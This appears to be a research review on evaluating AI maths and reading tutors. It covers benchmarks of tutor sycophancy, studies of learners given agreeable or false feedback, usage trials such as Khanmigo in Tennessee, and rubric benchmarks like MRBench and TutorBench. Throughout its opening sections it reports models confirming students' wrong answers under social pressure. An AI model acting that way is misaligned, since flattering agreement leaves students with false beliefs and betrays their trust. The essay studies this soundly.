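A model can learn to accept students' mistakes without being trained on ratings. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes training a model on greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user always gave the correct answer and the model confirmed it. The model learned to confirm wrong answers too, because checking an answer and simply agreeing with it had always led to the same response in training. Developers who train a tutor on conversations with students should therefore include many in which the student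 is wrong.

Rewarding a tutor for warmth might have the same effect. Tio, Sinha and Varakantham (2026), in *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?*, argue that tutors trained to encourage students end up affirming false statements, for instance by praising a student who says that ice freezes at 32°C. They found 83 such cases in about 135,000 words from one tutoring model and 40 in about 148,000 words from their own. But their comparison can't show that the training was responsible, because they had fewer than 1,000 words from each of the two untrained models, with one error in each, which is too little to give a reliable rate.

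Developers can also train AI tutors not to accept students' mistakes. In *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), an automated judge rejects any practice conversation in which the tutor confirms an incorrect step or a student's mistake remains uncorrected at the end.

### Tests of agreement under pressure

Mentioning a wrong answer can be enough to change a model's reply. Arvin (2025), in *Check My Work?*, tested five OpenAI models released in 2024 and 2025 on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from a standard test of general knowledge. Each model got every question five times, once on its own and four times with the student naming one or two of the options, as in "Is it C?" The named options sometimes included the right one.

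GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model, answered 68% of the plain questions correctly. Its accuracy rose by up to 15 points when the student named the right answer and fell by up to 15 when she named a wrong one. For GPT-4o, the total gap in accuracy between helpful and misleading suggestions was about 8 points. GPT-4.1 was more easily swayed than GPT-4o, although newer and generally more capable. A student who already half knows the answer therefore gets better help than one who doesn't.

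The models in Arvin's study had to reply with a single letter, which gave them no room to work through the question, and nobody argued with them. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) introduces EduFrameTrap, which is closer to tutoring. It contains 360 misconceptions, 60 each from maths, physics, economics, chemistry, biology and computer science. In each conversation the student states a misconception, the tutor replies, the student pushes back, and the tutor gives a second reply, which the researchers grade.

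The student pushes back by defending the mistake with an advanced idea that doesn't apply, such as relativity in a question about everyday motion, by saying that her notes agree with her, or by asking the tutor not to tell her she's wrong. She also states her view at one of three levels of confidence, so there are nine conversations per misconception and 3,240 in total. Kasneci and Kasneci kept 2,268 of these for the main results and tested two models from late 2025. The table shows how often a model's last reply accepted or blurred the misconception.

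| How the student pushes back | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced idea that doesn't apply | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Appeal to notes or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Request not to be told she's wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| All three | 14.2% | 14.0% |

The totals are almost identical, but the models failed with different kinds of student. GPT-5.2 most often accepted mistakes from a student who wanted reassurance, and Claude from one who used impressive terms. A school that saw only a single score might conclude that it could choose either model.

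The student's confidence had little effect on GPT-5.2. Claude accepted misplaced advanced ideas in 27% of conversations when the student was hesitant and 12% to 14% when she was more confident. Evidently, something other than insistence can also lead a model to agree.

The true rates may be higher. Two models, again GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did the first round of grading and disagreed on 530 replies. Kasneci and Kasneci read all 530 and judged 520 to be sycophantic. GPT-5.2 had passed all its own replies. The two researchers also read 98 replies that both models had passed and found 10 sycophantic. If the same share held for all the replies that both models passed, the overall rate would be about 23% instead of 14%. On the other hand, the researchers had designed the test and were looking for sycophancy. Because they graded only the last reply, some failures may also come from a tutor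 that had never corrected the misconception.

*Educational Sycophancy in Multi-Turn Student Interactions with Large Language Models* (2026), a Princeton thesis, tested eleven models on simulated school maths conversations. After answering correctly, the models were especially likely to switch to the student's wrong answer if she appealed to an authority, and least likely if she gave her reasoning. This is awkward for tutoring because a tutor most needs to hear the student's reasoning.

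TrussTutor-Bench includes a pressure test on newer models, although its student makes the opposite mistake. She insists that her correct solution is wrong, says that her friends, her professor and the answer key all disagree with it, and demands to know where the error is. Gemini 4 Argon confirmed the correct work 98.5% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 96.5% and Claude Fable 5.1 92.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model, did so 70.5% of the time.

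Models that were good at solving the problems didn't always score well here. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5% of the problems but confirmed only 78% of the correct solutions. The open-weight model GLM-5.3-Flash rejected half of the correct solutions to problems it had solved. Apostolakis and colleagues didn't ask a neutral question about correct work, so some of these rejections may not be due to pressure.

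The best current models have probably improved at resisting pressure, but many students won't use them. Free services and school products often run on smaller, cheaper models, and some of the cheaper models in both Arvin's test and this one were much easier to sway.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The student who used a faulty rule to work out that (−8) − (−5) = −3 comes from Imran and Bulathwela's *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026). They studied 20,964 answers by real students to 15 maths questions on Eedi, the platform from the British trial of LearnLM. Each answer came with a short written explanation, and experts had labelled the reasoning. In 343 cases, about 1.6%, the answer was right but the reasoning was wrong.

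Two questions accounted for 71% of these cases. One was (−8) − (−5), and the other asked for the missing number in A/10 = 9/15. In both, a common faulty method gives the right answer with those numbers. The question 2y = 24 almost never had this problem, because misunderstanding the equation doesn't lead to 12. Question writers can therefore prevent many of these cases by trying known mistakes on their numbers and changing the numbers if a mistake gives the right answer.

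Models often miss faulty reasoning when the answer is right. In a follow-up paper, *The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), Imran and Bulathwela tested three models on 3,702 of the answers. A small model they had trained for the task caught every wrong answer and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the sound ones. It was about 99% accurate overall, but it missed 26 of the 61 right answers that were based on faulty reasoning.

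Gemma 4, a larger model that reasons before it answers, caught 51 of the 61 but also wrongly flagged 18% of the students whose reasoning was sound. In 1,000 answers with the usual mix, it would correctly flag about 13 students and wrongly flag about 108.

Imran and Bulathwela suggest that the tutor respond to a flag with a question. It might give the student (−5) − (−8) and see whether she gets 3. If the flag is wrong, she has only done one extra problem, and explaining her reasoning is good practice anyway. But Gemma 4 also marked many sound explanations as too brief to judge, and in all about 38% of the students with sound reasoning would get an extra question. That many questions could frustrate students, as the human supervisors in the Eedi trial feared LearnLM's questions would. Nobody has yet tried the follow-up questions on students.

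### What happens to the learner

The tests so far show what tutors write. Three studies examined people who received false or agreeable feedback, with mixed results.

Bo and colleagues asked 24 undergraduates who were new to machine learning to repair two faulty machine learning programs, with 10 to 15 minutes for each. Each student used an agreeable chatbot for one program and a more corrective chatbot for the other. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received the same notes on the student's misconceptions, but the agreeable one had instructions to support the student's beliefs.

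Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in the program's performance with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the agreeable one. Before and after each task, they rated how sure they were that twelve statements about the program were true or false. Their confidence moved towards the right answers with the corrective chatbot but not reliably with the agreeable one. The number of statements they got right didn't differ significantly. Of the 24 students, 17 noticed no difference in how agreeable the chatbots were, and students rated the two as about equally helpful and reliable.

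The main result measures what students did with the chatbot's help, and they took the quiz minutes later. The agreeable chatbot was also an extreme case, since it was built to agree. The experiment shows that agreement can keep a beginner pursuing a wrong approach for 15 minutes, but it doesn't show the effect on a delayed test in a school.

In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues got a more surprising result. They randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups and gave each group twelve maths problems. One group got accurate AI feedback, one got feedback with errors in half of the messages, one got feedback with errors in every message, and one got no feedback. The learners who got errors in every message improved significantly more than those with no feedback, as did those with accurate feedback. They also took longer and reported more confusion than the learners with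 accurate feedback. Steinbach and colleagues think the learners who got errors in every message noticed them and thought harder as a result.

That doesn't make false feedback harmless. The final test repeated the questions from the first one, so it measured neither transfer nor retention. More importantly, the errors were in the explanations. A student may well notice that an explanation doesn't make sense, but she has little reason to question a tutor that agrees with her own mistake. People also become wary of a tutor that makes constant errors, but come to trust one that is right 95% of the time.

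The third study, *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025), supports this reading. Its participants learned science and technology topics online with a chatbot that made factual errors. Most had trouble spotting the errors, even with reading materials and internet access. The errors they missed reduced their learning and their confidence in their own ability. The study was quasi-experimental and took place outside school, so its estimate is less secure than one based on random assignment in a classroom.

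Together the studies suggest that false feedback does the most harm when the learner doesn't notice it. A tutor's agreement with the learner's own mistake is probably the hardest kind to notice. None of the three studies tested school students without the tool some weeks later, so we still don't know whether an accepted mistake lasts for years or only until the teacher hands back the homework.

### When a tutor should defer or soften

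Kasneci and Kasneci discuss several objections to their view that sycophancy in tutoring is a safety problem. The most practical is that a tutor should often defer to the teacher. Some teachers count 0 as a natural number and others don't, and a tutor should follow the convention the student's class uses. If it contradicts her notes on a point like that, it will confuse her and she may lose marks.

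Kasneci and Kasneci agree, and they don't count deference on conventions as a failure. The tutor fails when a student presses it to agree and it therefore accepts or substantially blurs a misconception that it ought to correct at her level. Suppose a student says her notes tell her to work out the tops and bottoms of fractions separately, so 1/2 + 1/3 must be 2/5. Her notes probably give the correct rule for multiplying fractions. The tutor can point that out and correct the mistake without contradicting the teacher.

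Another objection is that blunt correction can discourage students, so a soft reply may be better even if it is less clear. Kasneci and Kasneci acknowledge research showing that feedback sometimes lowers performance, but they answer that a tutor can be warm and still correct a mistake. If a student adds 1/2 and 1/3 and gets 2/5, the tutor could call that a sensible first try and then ask whether 2/5 is bigger or smaller than 1/2. The student may then see for herself that the sum can't be less than 1/2.

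That answer works in principle but makes grading harder. In a reply like this, the tutor doesn't say that 2/5 is wrong, so a grader who sees only that reply might think the tutor accepted it. The rule in *The Assistance Dilemma* handles such cases better because it lets a tutor take several turns, as long as the mistake is corrected by the end of the conversation. Evaluators would also have to record whether students stay to the end, since a student who leaves early may miss the correction.

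Some people would also say that agreeing too readily is a matter of quality rather than safety. Kasneci and Kasneci reply that students trust tutors and seldom check what they are told, so a reply that looks harmless can leave a lasting false belief. That is plausible, but as they point out, their benchmark doesn't show it. Whether sycophancy is a safety issue depends largely on how much harm it does, and only a trial with learners can measure that.

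### A trial that leaves nobody misinformed

Researchers could test whether students keep believing a tutor's error by teaching rules that exist only in the experiment. They can't reasonably have a tutor tell twelve-year-olds that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 and check a month later whether they still believe it.

Suppose a student spends a lesson with an AI tutor on four invented operations. One of them, written 3 ◇ 4, means "double the first number and add the second", so the answer is 10. A predictable mistake is to double the sum, which gives 14. For each operation, researchers randomly choose in advance whether the tutor will respond to the predictable mistake by correcting her, moving on without comment, or telling her she's right. A week later she takes an unaided test with new problems such as 5 ◇ 1, where the rule gives 11 and the mistake gives 12. Afterwards the researchers explain the correct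 rules and tell her the operations were made up.

The analysis would include only the cases where a student made the predictable mistake. Since the lottery came before the mistake, students who got different replies would be alike on average up to that point. The gap between "you're right" and no comment would show the harm of agreeing, and the gap between no comment and correction would show the value of correcting. If students repeated the mistake 50% of the time after no comment and 60% after agreement, the trial would need about 400 mistakes with each kind of reply to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is 1,200 mistakes in all, or 600 students who make two each.

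An invented rule is a poor substitute for a real mistake, which a student may have been making for two years and a teacher may later correct. A second trial could therefore use ordinary lessons and the AI tutor that a school already has. For a random half of the students, a checker would read each of the tutor's replies before the student saw it and replace any that accepted a mistake. The other half would use the tutor as it is. The checker could be a person, as in the Eedi trial, or a program that works out the maths itself, like the one that Khanmigo runs on students' messages.

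A week later everyone would take an unaided test. The researchers would wait until after the test to run the checker on the other half's conversations, so that nobody knowingly withheld a correction. They would then send each of those students an explanation of any mistake the tutor had accepted. No student would have a worse tutor than before, and the comparison group would have their mistakes corrected, which doesn't happen now.

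Whole test scores would be too insensitive for this trial. If each student makes 40 mistakes in a unit and the tutor accepts 5% of them, only two per student are affected. The researchers should instead compare the mistakes that the tutor's draft accepted in each half of the trial. In one half the student received that draft, and in the other she received a correction. The test would include a question for each common mistake, with numbers chosen so that the mistake gives a recognisable wrong answer, such as 2/9 for 1/4 + 1/5. Any mistake that the checker overlooked would go uncorrected in both halves, so people would also need to read a sample of the conversations.

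## Whether students use the tutor, and for what

A tutor can correct a mistake only if the student is talking to it, and many students never start a conversation. Suppose a tutor always finds the missing skill, never gives an answer too early and never accepts a wrong one. Students will still learn little from it if they seldom open it, if they type "idk" until the lesson ends, or if it takes the place of something that taught them more. A rough formula combines these conditions:

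total effect = hours of use × (share of those hours used well × learning per well-used hour − learning per hour of what the student would otherwise have done)

The table applies it to four invented schools that use the same tutor. In all four, a student gains 0.02 SD from an hour of real work with the tutor and nothing from an hour of clicking around.

| School | Hours of use a year | Share used well | Learning per hour of the activity replaced | Total effect |
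| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 30 | 100% | 0.005 SD | 0.45 SD |
| B | 10 | 100% | 0.005 SD | 0.15 SD |
| C | 10 | 50% | 0.005 SD | 0.05 SD |
| D | 10 | 50% | 0.015 SD | −0.05 SD |

If the developer improves the tutor's replies so that students learn 50% more in a well-used hour, the effect in school C rises from 0.05 to 0.10 SD. If students there instead use all ten hours well, the effect rises to 0.15 SD with no improvement in the replies. In school D, the tutor's replies are as good as in school A, but it does harm because it replaces fairly good teaching.

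### Khanmigo in Tennessee

Khanmigo is the AI tutor of Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers free online lessons and exercises. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report a two-year trial of Khanmigo in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, where the NUMI experiment also took place. They believe it is the largest and longest trial of an AI tutor in public schools so far.

In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades. Students in those grades who were behind in maths practised on Khan Academy during the daily remedial session they already attended, a small-group block of 25 to 40 minutes. The platform set exercises at each student's level, and students could click once to open Khanmigo, which gave hints and asked questions but did not give answers. Students in the other grades had their usual remedial sessions, which in 14 of the 18 schools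 included other practice software without a conversational tutor.

Students in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 SD a year more on a standard maths test over the two years. The gain was 0.02 SD in the first year, which could easily be chance, and 0.08 SD in the second. The programme cost about $15 per student per year, so even a small gain may be good value.

The gain may owe little to the AI. Dividing it by the hours students practised gives about 0.007 SD per hour. A separate quasi-experimental study of Khan Academy without Khanmigo found an average gain of 0.0047 SD per hour, and 0.0086 SD in the classrooms that got the most out of their practice. The Tennessee figure falls between the two, but it is imprecise, so the tutor may still have made a modest contribution. Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the test scores can be explained without the AI.

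In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, emphasises a larger gain of 0.14 SD, the estimate for a full year of active participation. That figure comes from the second year alone. Students left the remedial sessions as their scores improved, and the group spent only about 60% of its time that year in the programme, so the researchers divided the 0.084 SD effect by that share. The calculation assumes that students got no benefit from the programme after leaving it. If they kept some benefit, 0.14 SD is too high. That estimate is also for the whole package of exercises, schedule and tutor.

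The researchers had detailed message records for 563 students in the second year, 96% of whom sent Khanmigo at least one message. But the median student sent no messages on two-thirds of the days she practised, and **messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which she made a mistake**. On average, a student had about 100 such sessions during the year and used the tutor in about 17.

Not asking for help is sometimes harmless, since a student who sees at once that she dropped a minus sign doesn't need a tutor. But the schools had identified these students as behind, so it is unlikely that five in six of their mistakes were slips. A more useful measure would be how often students asked for help after getting the same kind of problem wrong twice.

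The timetable allowed more than two hours of practice a week, but students averaged only about 30 minutes on the platform, partly because schools shortened or cancelled sessions for tests, assemblies and staff absences. Among students still in the programme, weekly practice rose from 42 to 48 minutes during the second year, but conversations with the tutor stayed at about 2.6 a week.

### What students typed

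Oreopoulos and Low sorted every message students sent during maths exercises. They classified clicks and numbers by rule and the rest with a language model.

| Kind of message | Share | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bare answer to a question from Khanmigo | 39.4% | "2 rectangles" |
| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% | A button that asks the tutor to check the answer |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% | A student asks what "perpendicular" means |
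| Low effort | 12.6% | "idk", or a request for the answer |
| Off task | 9.3% | A request for an essay on the history of pizza |

One student asked for the answer because the problem was already marked wrong, so there was no point in doing it again. That makes sense if the student only wants to finish the exercise, because Khanmigo's questions come after the problem is marked, when answering them no longer helps with that.

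The bare answers are harder to judge. When Khanmigo asked a student how she had got 48, she typed "6 x 8", which showed that she had found the area of a rectangle when the problem was about a triangle. Oreopoulos and Low point out that a tutor that teaches by asking questions invites such replies, so a short answer may reflect either minimal effort or a student doing what the tutor asked. Their count can't distinguish between these, but it does show that students rarely explained a step or asked a mathematical question of their own.

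In January 2026 Khan Academy changed the chat window so that it opened by itself when an exercise loaded. This did not detectably change the share of sessions in which students sent a message, or the share after mistakes. According to Oreopoulos and Low, Khan Academy's leaders have since described the tutor as "a non-event" for most students and have redesigned it to take part throughout practice, though too late for the trial.

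### A person to encourage use

If students don't use an AI tutor on their own, an adult or an older student might persuade them to. Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *Access is Not Enough*, tested this in two American school districts with an AI platform that teaches reading. Every child in the two trials was supposed to use the platform for at least two 30-minute sessions a week. The researchers randomly assigned some to small groups with a human tutor, who did not teach reading but checked in with the children, kept them working, fixed technical problems and talked over the session at the end.

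| | District A | District B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Children | 174 in grades 1–5 | 181 in grades 1–3 |
| Setting | After-school programme | School day |
| Human tutors | Programme staff | Middle school students |
| Children working alone who ever used the platform | 61% | 53% |
| Average weekly minutes, working alone | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| Extra weekly minutes with a human tutor | about 1 | 4.4 |
| Extra stories read with a human tutor | 71% | 80% |

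The human tutors increased children's use of the platform, even though check-ins and discussion took up half of each session. But the children had started from almost no use, and over the whole study the tutors added about 22 minutes of reading practice per child in District A and 98 minutes in District B. The platform's provider says that benefits typically begin at about 30 minutes a week.

Reading scores did not improve in either district, and the formula gives little reason to expect that they would. If reading practice raised scores at the same rate as maths practice did in Tennessee, 98 extra minutes would add little more than 0.01 SD. With only 36 children in District B's tutored group, an effect would have needed to be about 0.37 SD to be statistically significant, before any adjustment for earlier scores. The trials also had no group without the platform, so they couldn't have shown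 whether it teaches reading. In Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026), Robinson said her team never got close to the amount of use needed to find out whether AI tutoring works.

The children who used the platform on their own tended to be higher achievers and were less likely to receive special education services. Averages for users alone would therefore make the platform look more effective than it is, and a school that buys it to help its weakest readers may mostly reach other students. In the Mindspark programme in Rajasthan, gains were likewise larger with more time on the platform, but students there did spend the time.

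### When the tutor takes the place of other study

The formula's last term is the hardest to observe, because nobody records the reading a student skipped. A trial at the University of Maryland seems at first to have measured it. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues followed 2,379 undergraduates in the autumn of 2025. The university had built a chatbot on GPT-4o that drew on materials each instructor selected, and the researchers randomly assigned instructors to add it to their course sites or to teach as usual.

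Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower where students had the chatbot. Page views on the course site were 0.37 SD lower, days of activity 0.51 SD lower, and participation (quizzes, assignments and discussion posts) 0.90 SD lower. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower, a difference that was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Liu and colleagues suggest that a tutor may reduce students' engagement with existing learning activities without improving their performance.

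Students mostly asked the chatbot for things they could have looked up. About 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were for practice or test preparation, and under 1% were for feedback on the student's own work. This would be consistent with students asking the chatbot instead of reading, practising or asking their instructor.

The problem with this explanation is that few students used the chatbot. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that, by the researchers' own account, only about 15% of students with access ever opened it, and about 40% of those did so once. Nearly all the use was in one or two science courses, around exam dates. Most instructors left the chatbot in its default mode, which answers directly, and only two ended the term with the mode that guides students towards an answer. Bartanen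 thinks such large effects from so little use are implausible.

Simple arithmetic supports him. If the chatbot affected only the students who opened it, dividing the 0.29 SD fall in grades by 15% gives an average loss of 1.9 SD among them, enough to move the median student to about the 3rd percentile. The same division for participation gives a fall of 6 SD, which is not credible for a tool that many of them opened only once.

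Therefore, either the assignment affected students who never used the chatbot, or much of the difference has another source. Liu and colleagues write that readers should consider the wider AI environment at the university. For example, an official chatbot may have made students feel freer to use ChatGPT for their coursework, but the trial provides little evidence on whether that happened.

The other source could be the instructors. According to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026), 15 of the 30 instructors got the chatbot. The trial has thousands of students, but it compares two groups of 15 instructors who set their own assignments and give their own grades. Suppose instructors' average grades differ by 0.4 SD even when they teach similar students. Two random groups of 15 would then differ by at least 0.15 SD about 30% of the time, even without a chatbot. Matching instructors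 by course reduces this problem, but two instructors who teach the same course can still grade very differently, and the comparison within identical courses leaves out some of the 30.

Site activity also depends on the instructor. A section with a weekly online quiz will record far more participation than one with paper quizzes, however hard the students work. Liu and colleagues expected some decline in page views, since students can ask the chatbot when an essay is due instead of looking it up. Lower site activity could therefore mean less studying, quicker answers to routine questions, or a course with less to do online.

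If using the chatbot lowered grades, the losses should be concentrated in the one or two courses where students used it, and excluding those courses should remove most of the effect. The researchers could test this, and could also compare the grades each instructor gave in earlier terms to see whether the instructors with the chatbot were already stricter. Until these checks are done, the trial is weak evidence that the tutor harmed students, and even weaker evidence that AI tutors in general do. Liu and colleagues accept part of this criticism, saying that their findings concern the chatbot as configured and don't establish the effects of more guided tutoring.

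Other research suggests that students needn't give up reading when they get a tutor. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, randomly assigned 334 university students preparing for an exam to a textbook alone, a textbook with an AI tutor, or a textbook with a tutor they could open only after reading on their own. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD, and students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to read first. The students were rewarded for doing well on the exam and had a set period to study, so they had less reason to skip the reading than an undergraduate with other courses to study for.

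### Sessions that a teacher leads

Most of the trials with larger gains, including the Sierra Leone trial of Gemini, made the tutor part of a lesson. Oreopoulos and Low cite a trial in eleven Ghanaian schools where students used Rori, a WhatsApp maths tutor, in two scheduled sessions a week and gained about 0.36 SD. A World Bank trial in Nigeria also found gains when teachers led scheduled sessions with a chatbot, but these took place after school, so some of the benefit may come from the extra teaching time.

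Scheduling time isn't enough to ensure use. The Tennessee schools scheduled Khan Academy every day, and the children in the reading trials had set times for their platform. Sierra Leone differed in that the task itself was to talk to the tutor. In Tennessee, the task was the exercise, which students could complete without sending the tutor any messages.

But that is only one of the differences. Students in Tennessee already had small remedial groups and, in most schools, other software, so the tutor probably replaced a more useful activity there. To isolate the teacher's role, researchers would have to give the same tutor to two groups of classes in the same schools, with teachers leading the conversations in one group and leaving them to the students in the other.

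Teachers may also raise use by setting work. Barshay reports on Goblins, an AI maths tutor that 6,000 students in an Arizona school district had in 2025–26, with problems assigned by their teachers. Half of the students solved at least two problems a week, but only 6% spent half an hour a week on it. The half who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on the year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. Because nobody assigned use at random, the students who did more may have been keener anyway, so the use figures are more informative than the gain.

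### Behaviours to test

Whether and how students use a tutor depends partly on its own behaviour and partly on things outside it, such as the school timetable.

One is stepping in after an error without being asked. Khanmigo mostly waited, while the tutors in NUMI and in Asher and colleagues' fence experiment started the conversation themselves. The evaluator can run a simulated student who submits a wrong answer and then types nothing, and record whether the tutor responds, how soon, and whether its first message concerns that error. An open chat window shouldn't count as a response, given what happened in January 2026. The test also needs students who fix their own slips within a few seconds, because a tutor that interrupts them wastes their time and may teach them to ignore it.

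Simulated students will answer any question, so evaluators also need real students. Each time a student makes a mistake, a platform can choose at random whether the tutor speaks first or waits. Detecting a gap as large as NUMI's (40% against 32% of students right on the next attempt) would take about 1,100 mistakes, or somewhat more because mistakes by the same student are similar. The 563 students in Tennessee had about fifty times that many sessions with a mistake in a year. This design quickly shows whether students respond to the tutor. To find out whether they learn more, researchers would have to keep each student on one version for some weeks and then give everyone an unaided test.

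Another behaviour to test is drawing out a student's reasoning when she types only an answer. Suppose a student solving x/2 + x/3 = 10 replies "25". If the tutor only says the answer is wrong, it gets no information about her method, and asking her to "explain your reasoning" will often get "idk". The tutor might instead ask what she got when she added x/2 and x/3. She can answer that in a few characters, and her answer would show that she wrote 2x/5. Evaluators can send the tutor a set of bare answers, some right and some wrong, and count how often it gets a usable step within two replies. The script should include a student who says "idk" twice, because a tutor is most likely to give up or hand over the answer at that point.

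A natural measure with real students is the share of student messages that contain a question or a step of reasoning, and Khanmigo's 14.5% is a baseline. A tutor could inflate this share by refusing to continue until the student types a sentence, but that might drive her away, so evaluators should report it together with the number of students who stop replying. They should also let students speak or choose between two possible steps, as NUMI's tutor did, because a twelve-year-old who won't type an explanation may still have one in mind.

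A tutor can also send the student back to her course materials. When an undergraduate asks what a standard error is the night before an exam, the tutor can explain it, name the page of this week's reading that covers it and suggest the second problem in the set. The evaluator needs the course materials to check that the page exists and fits the question. The experiment by Fischer and colleagues is a reason not to make the reading a condition of getting help.

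There is some evidence that messages from software can lead students to use other support. In *Let’s Chat*, Meyer, Page and colleagues tested a chatbot without generative AI that messaged students in large undergraduate courses. The chatbot raised their final grades and their use of academic supports such as tutoring. It contacted students first, whereas the one in Maryland waited for questions.

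Whether a referral works depends on what the student does next, so evaluators should track that as well as grade the reply. They can count how many students open the page, attempt the problem and hand in the week's quiz, and compare the counts with those of students who have no tutor. The same instructor should teach both groups and use the same quizzes, so that differences between instructors don't affect the comparison. Someone who doesn't know which students had the tutor should mark the exam. A survey of total study time in both groups would cover reading and problem sets done on paper, which a course site can't record.

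## Scoring tutor replies without measuring learning

Rubric benchmarks are much quicker to run than trials, so researchers use them far more often. To build one for tutoring, they usually collect dialogues that end just after a student makes a mistake. Each model being tested writes the tutor's next reply, and people or another model grade it.

### Eight criteria and one reply

*Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2024) introduced MRBench, a benchmark of this kind for school maths. It uses 60 dialogues between real tutors and primary school pupils, and 132 in which a human tutor taught a language model playing a student. Seven models wrote a reply to each dialogue. Four trained graders marked these and the human tutors' replies, 1,596 in total, on eight criteria. The graders had postgraduate degrees in computer science but were not required to have teaching experience.

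Suppose a student solving x/2 + x/3 = 10 writes 2x/5 = 10 and then x = 25. An AI tutor replies: "Good start! Look again at how you added x/2 and x/3. Fractions need the same denominator before you can add them, so rewrite both as sixths and try again."

| Criterion | What the grader asks | Wanted grade | Grade for this reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistake identification | Does the tutor recognise that there is a mistake? | Yes | Yes |
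| Mistake location | Does the tutor point to where it is? | Yes | Yes, the addition |
| Revealing the answer | Does the tutor give the final answer? | No | No, x = 12 doesn't appear |
| Guidance | Is there correct and relevant help? | Yes | Yes, the rule about denominators |
| Actionability | Is it clear what the student should do next? | Yes | Yes, rewrite both fractions |
| Coherence | Does the reply fit what the student wrote? | Yes | Yes |
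| Tone | Is it encouraging, neutral or offensive? | Encouraging | Encouraging |
| Human-likeness | Does it sound natural? | Yes | Yes |

The reply gets the best grade on every criterion, but it may not teach the student much. It tells her to use sixths, although choosing the denominator was the step she needed to work out. Graders don't count this hint as revealing the answer, because the criterion covers only the final answer. The tutor also never found out why she added the denominators. If she doesn't know that 1/2 equals 3/6, she can't follow the advice, but the grades stay the same because graders never see what she does next.

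MRBench reports the share of a tutor's replies that get the desired grade. The table shows results on four of the criteria for two models and the human tutors.

| Who replied | Recognised the mistake | Withheld the answer | Made the next step clear | Encouraging tone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 53% | 46% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 94% | 81% | 74% | 16% |
| Expert human tutors | 76% | 91% | 76% | 92% |
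| Novice human tutors (60 replies) | 43% | 80% | 2% | 90% |

Maurya and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was good at answering questions but a relatively poor tutor. The model also recognised more mistakes than the experts did, perhaps because human tutors often question a step without calling it wrong. In *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring*, Abdulsalam and Aroyehun (2025) report that one human tutor's whole reply to a maths mistake was "Why are you adding 10mph?" A grader could reasonably mark that reply as recognising the mistake or as missing it.

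### TutorBench and TutorGym

*TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues), from the data company Scale AI, has 1,490 samples, each with its own rubric. The samples come from high school courses in six subjects, including physics, biology and statistics, and more than half contain an image, such as a photo of a student's handwriting. In about a third of the samples the model has to clear up a student's confusion about an explanation, in another third it has to assess the student's work, and in the rest it has to give a hint.

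Experts wrote between 3 and 39 pass/fail criteria for each sample, and Claude Sonnet 4 judges whether a reply meets them. Important criteria are worth 5 points and minor ones 1 point, while serious faults cost 5:

score = (points earned − points lost for faults) ÷ most points a reply could earn

In one sample, a student asks for a hint on a standard deviation problem. The criteria include 5 points for explaining that the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, 1 point for clear formatting, and −5 for revealing the answer, 2.74. On these three criteria alone, a clearly formatted reply that explains the square root and withholds the answer scores 6/6. A clearly formatted reply scores 1/6 if it explains the square root but also reveals the answer, or if it withholds the answer but never mentions the square root.

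The model's reply that Srinivasa and colleagues print is of that last sort. It prompts the student to check whether her average includes two of the groups in the data, and it doesn't go on to the square root. That may well be the better hint for a student who hasn't got the average right yet.

OpenAI's study mode, a version of ChatGPT that teaches through back-and-forth conversation, had a similar problem. It scored 47%, compared with 55% for plain GPT-5, because its replies often covered only part of the solution and ended with a question, so they met fewer criteria. Srinivasa and colleagues left it out of their main ranking for this reason. A tutor that teaches over ten short messages will score lower on TutorBench than one that explains everything at once, even if students learn more from it.

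*TutorGym* (Weitekamp, Siddiqui and MacLellan, 2025) evaluates models without using judges. It connects them to older tutoring programs, covering 223 kinds of exercise, that already contain the correct next steps at each stage of a problem. At each stage, the model has to mark a student's step as right or wrong, or supply the next step itself, and *TutorGym* compares its answer with the program's.

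They tested four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V2.5. The best model on each of three tutoring platforms supplied a correct next step 52% to 71% of the time, and no model caught more than half of the wrong steps. On one platform, Haiku accepted 92% of the correct steps but caught 11% of the wrong ones, so it approved nearly every step.

Weitekamp and colleagues describe the models as no better than chance at spotting wrong steps, which is a little harsh. On another platform, Sonnet accepted 87% of the right steps and caught 47% of the wrong ones, while a coin toss would get 50% of each. Sonnet therefore did better than chance overall, but a tutor that misses about half of all mistakes is still a bad tutor.

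### Which tests are largely solved

Current models notice most mistakes in neatly typed work, which is one of the skills these tests score. The best models on MRBench did so 94% of the time in 2024, and the newer models that Apostolakis and colleagues tested on engineering problems nearly always did. TutorGym's published results come from much older models, so they are probably a poor guide to current ones.

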